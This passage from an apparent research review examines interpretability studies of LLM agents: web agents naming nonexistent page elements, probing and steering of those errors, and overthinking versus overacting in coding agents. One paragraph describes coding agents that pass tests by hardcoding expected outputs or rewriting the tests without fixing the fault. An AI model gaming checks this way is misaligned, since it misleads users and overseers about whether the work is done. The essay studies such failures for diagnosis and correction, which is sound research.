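An agent can also try to do something the page doesn't allow. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied a model that names page elements that aren't there. They ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on live websites, with a prompt that described the page, listed the available actions and forbade all others. Over 300 runs, 32.6% of the model's 2,071 actions were not on the list.

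One task was to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of CarMax, a car dealer. The model tried to type into a box labelled "Search make, model, or keyword" that wasn't on the list. It could have clicked "Shop" instead. Many of the invented elements had names like "Search", "Explore" or "Find", and Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the model often commits to a strategy that doesn't suit the website. On this reading, the model decides to search for the car before checking whether the page has a search box.

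Passing the activity at intermediate layers straight to the model's output stage gives a prediction at each of those layers. In failed cases, these predictions settled on generic labels such as "Search" and "Enter" in the last quarter of the network. At layer 24, the top prediction was often the Chinese word for "search", which changed to the English word in later layers. A Chinese label is unlikely to have come from the page, so the model seems to arrive at the general idea of searching before the wording.

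The other evidence comes from linear probes. At the last token of the prompt, a probe predicted with an AUC of 0.80 whether the coming action would be invented. Aghzal and colleagues say that the model's commitment is already encoded at that point. But the model probably invents actions more often on some pages than others, for instance those without a search box, so the probe could be detecting the kind of page, much as probes of the coding agents could be detecting task difficulty. Comparing several attempts on the same page would show whether it is. The probes did better still when the model begins to describe the element, even at the first layer, where they were probably reading the text the model had just written.

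Steering gives stronger evidence. Aghzal and colleagues pushed the model's activity at layer 17 towards the valid side of the probe, just as the model began to describe the element. This corrected 85% of invented actions and turned 7% of valid ones into invented ones. The published percentages fit 35 corrections in 41 cases, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 72% to 93% for the correction rate. In 1,000 actions like those in the study, steering would reduce the number of invented ones from 326 to about 95, half of which would be new errors. A corrected action is only known to appear on the list and may not help with the task.

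At the best setting, editing at the end of the prompt corrected only 41.5% of cases and broke 10.8% of valid actions. If the model had fully settled its strategy by then, an edit there should work about as well as a later one, unless later tokens recover the strategy from the prompt. It seems safer to say that the model tends towards an unsuitable strategy before it writes, and that the decision can still change while it writes.

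The direction also depends partly on formatting. When the researchers replaced the JSON list of actions with a numbered list, the same steering vector corrected 58% of cases instead of 85%. A direction that represented only "this element isn't on the page" should have carried over better.

### A steerable direction without a compact circuit

If a few components produced these errors, researchers could correct them by adjusting those components. Aghzal and colleagues tried this by changing the strength of attention heads and feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately. Their best combination tripled the strength of the attention heads in layer 22 and halved that of the feed-forward blocks in layers 22 to 24. It corrected 8.9% of invented actions but made 2.4% of valid ones invalid.

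Disturbing one component at a time did produce invalid actions, but they differed from the model's natural errors. Amplifying the feed-forward block at layer 15 tenfold turned a valid element name into an unusable string beginning "VA R-1000000000". The natural errors are well-formed names for elements that websites often have but the current page lacks. This resembles the difference between failing at execution and failing at planning, though such a large amplification may produce nonsense whatever the component normally does.

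The researchers also looked for the part of the prompt that leads the model to invent "Search". Adding noise to the list of actions cut the probability of "Search" to 0.33, while adding it to the task description or the start of the element's description left the probability at about 0.67. The model therefore depends on the list even when it names something that isn't there, which is evidence against the simplest version of the idea that it ignores the page. Restoring the original activity recovered the most probability at the last layer, but that layer is too close to the output to reveal much.

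In about half of the valid steps, the model had used the same element earlier in the run. In these cases, noise in the list often made no difference, because the model could copy the element's name from its record of past actions. A researcher who tested only these steps would conclude that the list hardly matters.

This is good evidence that no small set of attention heads and feed-forward blocks controls the error by itself. But the error could still have a location, because a single vector at one layer and one position corrected most cases. The contributions of many components apparently combine into a direction that researchers can find. This is consistent with the location claim, which covers patterns in the residual stream as well as groups of components. The drop after the format change is a bigger problem, because a supervisor would have limited use for a location that shifts with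 the layout of the prompt.

### Three assumptions that agents violate

Aghzal and colleagues argue that the usual methods for explaining language models rest on assumptions that agents violate. One such assumption, localizability, is that a small set of components and positions within a single step accounts for a behaviour. The results suggest looking for a planning level by searching for directions that many components write to, and by patching several positions at once, since the agent's history may contain the same information.

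Stationarity lets researchers compare two runs that differ in one controlled respect. Aghzal and colleagues tried to make such pairs by deleting the action the model had chosen and running the model again. Only 38% of the deletions produced an invented action. One step later, the two runs chose the same element in 28% of cases, and they were often on different pages. Swapping activity between runs this different changes many things at once.

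This affects some tests for a planning level more than others. Within a single step, researchers can still give an agent the same screenshot with two different requests. Stability and direction are harder to test because they require following the agent over many steps. Live websites add avoidable difficulty. Researchers could instead use a simulated site that they can reset, and replay the same pages in both runs, at least until the agent's clicks lead elsewhere.

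Temporal locality is the assumption that a decision forms at the moment it shows in behavior. If this assumption is wrong, a researcher who examines a mistaken click may find only competent execution of an earlier choice. The coffee-making network, for example, lost track of the sugar several steps before reaching for it again. The web agent evidence covers a much shorter interval. The probe at the end of the prompt predicts an action that the model writes a few dozen tokens later in the same step, but nobody tested whether a probe could predict that action one or two pages earlier.

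*Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, an earlier position paper by Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, lists a closed system as another assumption. The same internal computation can succeed one day and fail the next because a website has changed. Labeling activity by task success can therefore give identical plans different labels, which is a reason to label it by the chosen subgoal instead.

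The paper also separates surface-level failures, such as a missing bracket in an action, from trajectory-level failures, such as going to Wikipedia when the user asked for statistics from ESPN. This is close to the distinction between execution and planning. The paper predicts that existing methods will work better on surface-level failures because the error is visible in the output. It also responds to the objection that more careful experiments with existing methods would be enough, arguing that these methods yield only partial insights. That description fits the results so far, but the results come from one seven-billion-parameter model, so they can't show the most these methods could achieve.

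### Thinking too much and acting too much

Coding agents show another imbalance between reasoning and action. *TACT* (Sui, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways these agents deteriorate over long runs. An overthinking agent keeps reasoning about information it already has. An overacting agent keeps issuing commands without taking in the latest results or gathering new evidence.

Sui and colleagues labelled the steps of agent runs as overthinking, overacting or well calibrated. They found one direction in the model's activity that leads from calibrated steps towards overthinking and another that leads towards overacting. These directions separate the kinds of step with an AUC of about 0.9. Their method measures how far each new step moves along these directions and pulls it back if it goes too far. Across three benchmarks, this raised the average share of solved tasks by 5.8 percentage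 points for Qwen3.5-27B and by 4.8 for Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, and cut the number of steps by up to 26%.

The gains suggest that researchers can adjust the balance between thinking and acting inside a model. But the two directions don't correspond to a planner and an executor. An agent can overthink a trivial command or act hastily on a good plan, and steering it back changes how long it deliberates, not which subgoal it pursues. The high AUC may also partly reflect style, since a step full of repeated reasoning looks different from a bare command. The method would provide better evidence about control levels if steering an agent away from overthinking left its choice of files and repairs unchanged.

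*Steering Away From Shortcuts*, a thesis from UC San Diego, deals with a failure that may suit such tests better. Some coding agents pass a program's tests by writing the expected outputs into the code, or by rewriting the tests, instead of fixing the fault. These shortcuts can take as much skill with files and commands as a real repair. If an intervention switched the agent from the shortcut to the repair without making its editing less competent, it would change the subgoal without harming execution.

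### Models trained to act and models told to act

None of the evidence on action values or invented elements comes from an agent trained end to end in the strict sense. Luo and colleagues prompted general-purpose models to choose one action at a time, and Aghzal and colleagues did the same with a single model. Sui and colleagues also used general-purpose models, though models that recent have probably had some training on agent tasks.

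This matters most when a model represents which action is better but picks a worse one. Reinforcement learning directly penalises that choice, while a prompted model may never have been trained that way on a grid or shop task. The gap between value and choice could therefore be much smaller, or absent, in an agent like Qwen-CUA.

Luo and colleagues' method could test whether evaluation and action selection are separate functions in a model. Researchers would fit the value probe to a model, train the model on WebShop by reinforcement learning, and apply the same probe again. If the model's choices improved while the decoded values stayed as accurate as before, training would have changed how the model selects actions but not its evaluation. If both changed together, the case for two functions would be weaker. Training can also rotate the directions in which a model stores information, so researchers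 would also have to fit a new probe to the trained model before concluding that its values had changed.
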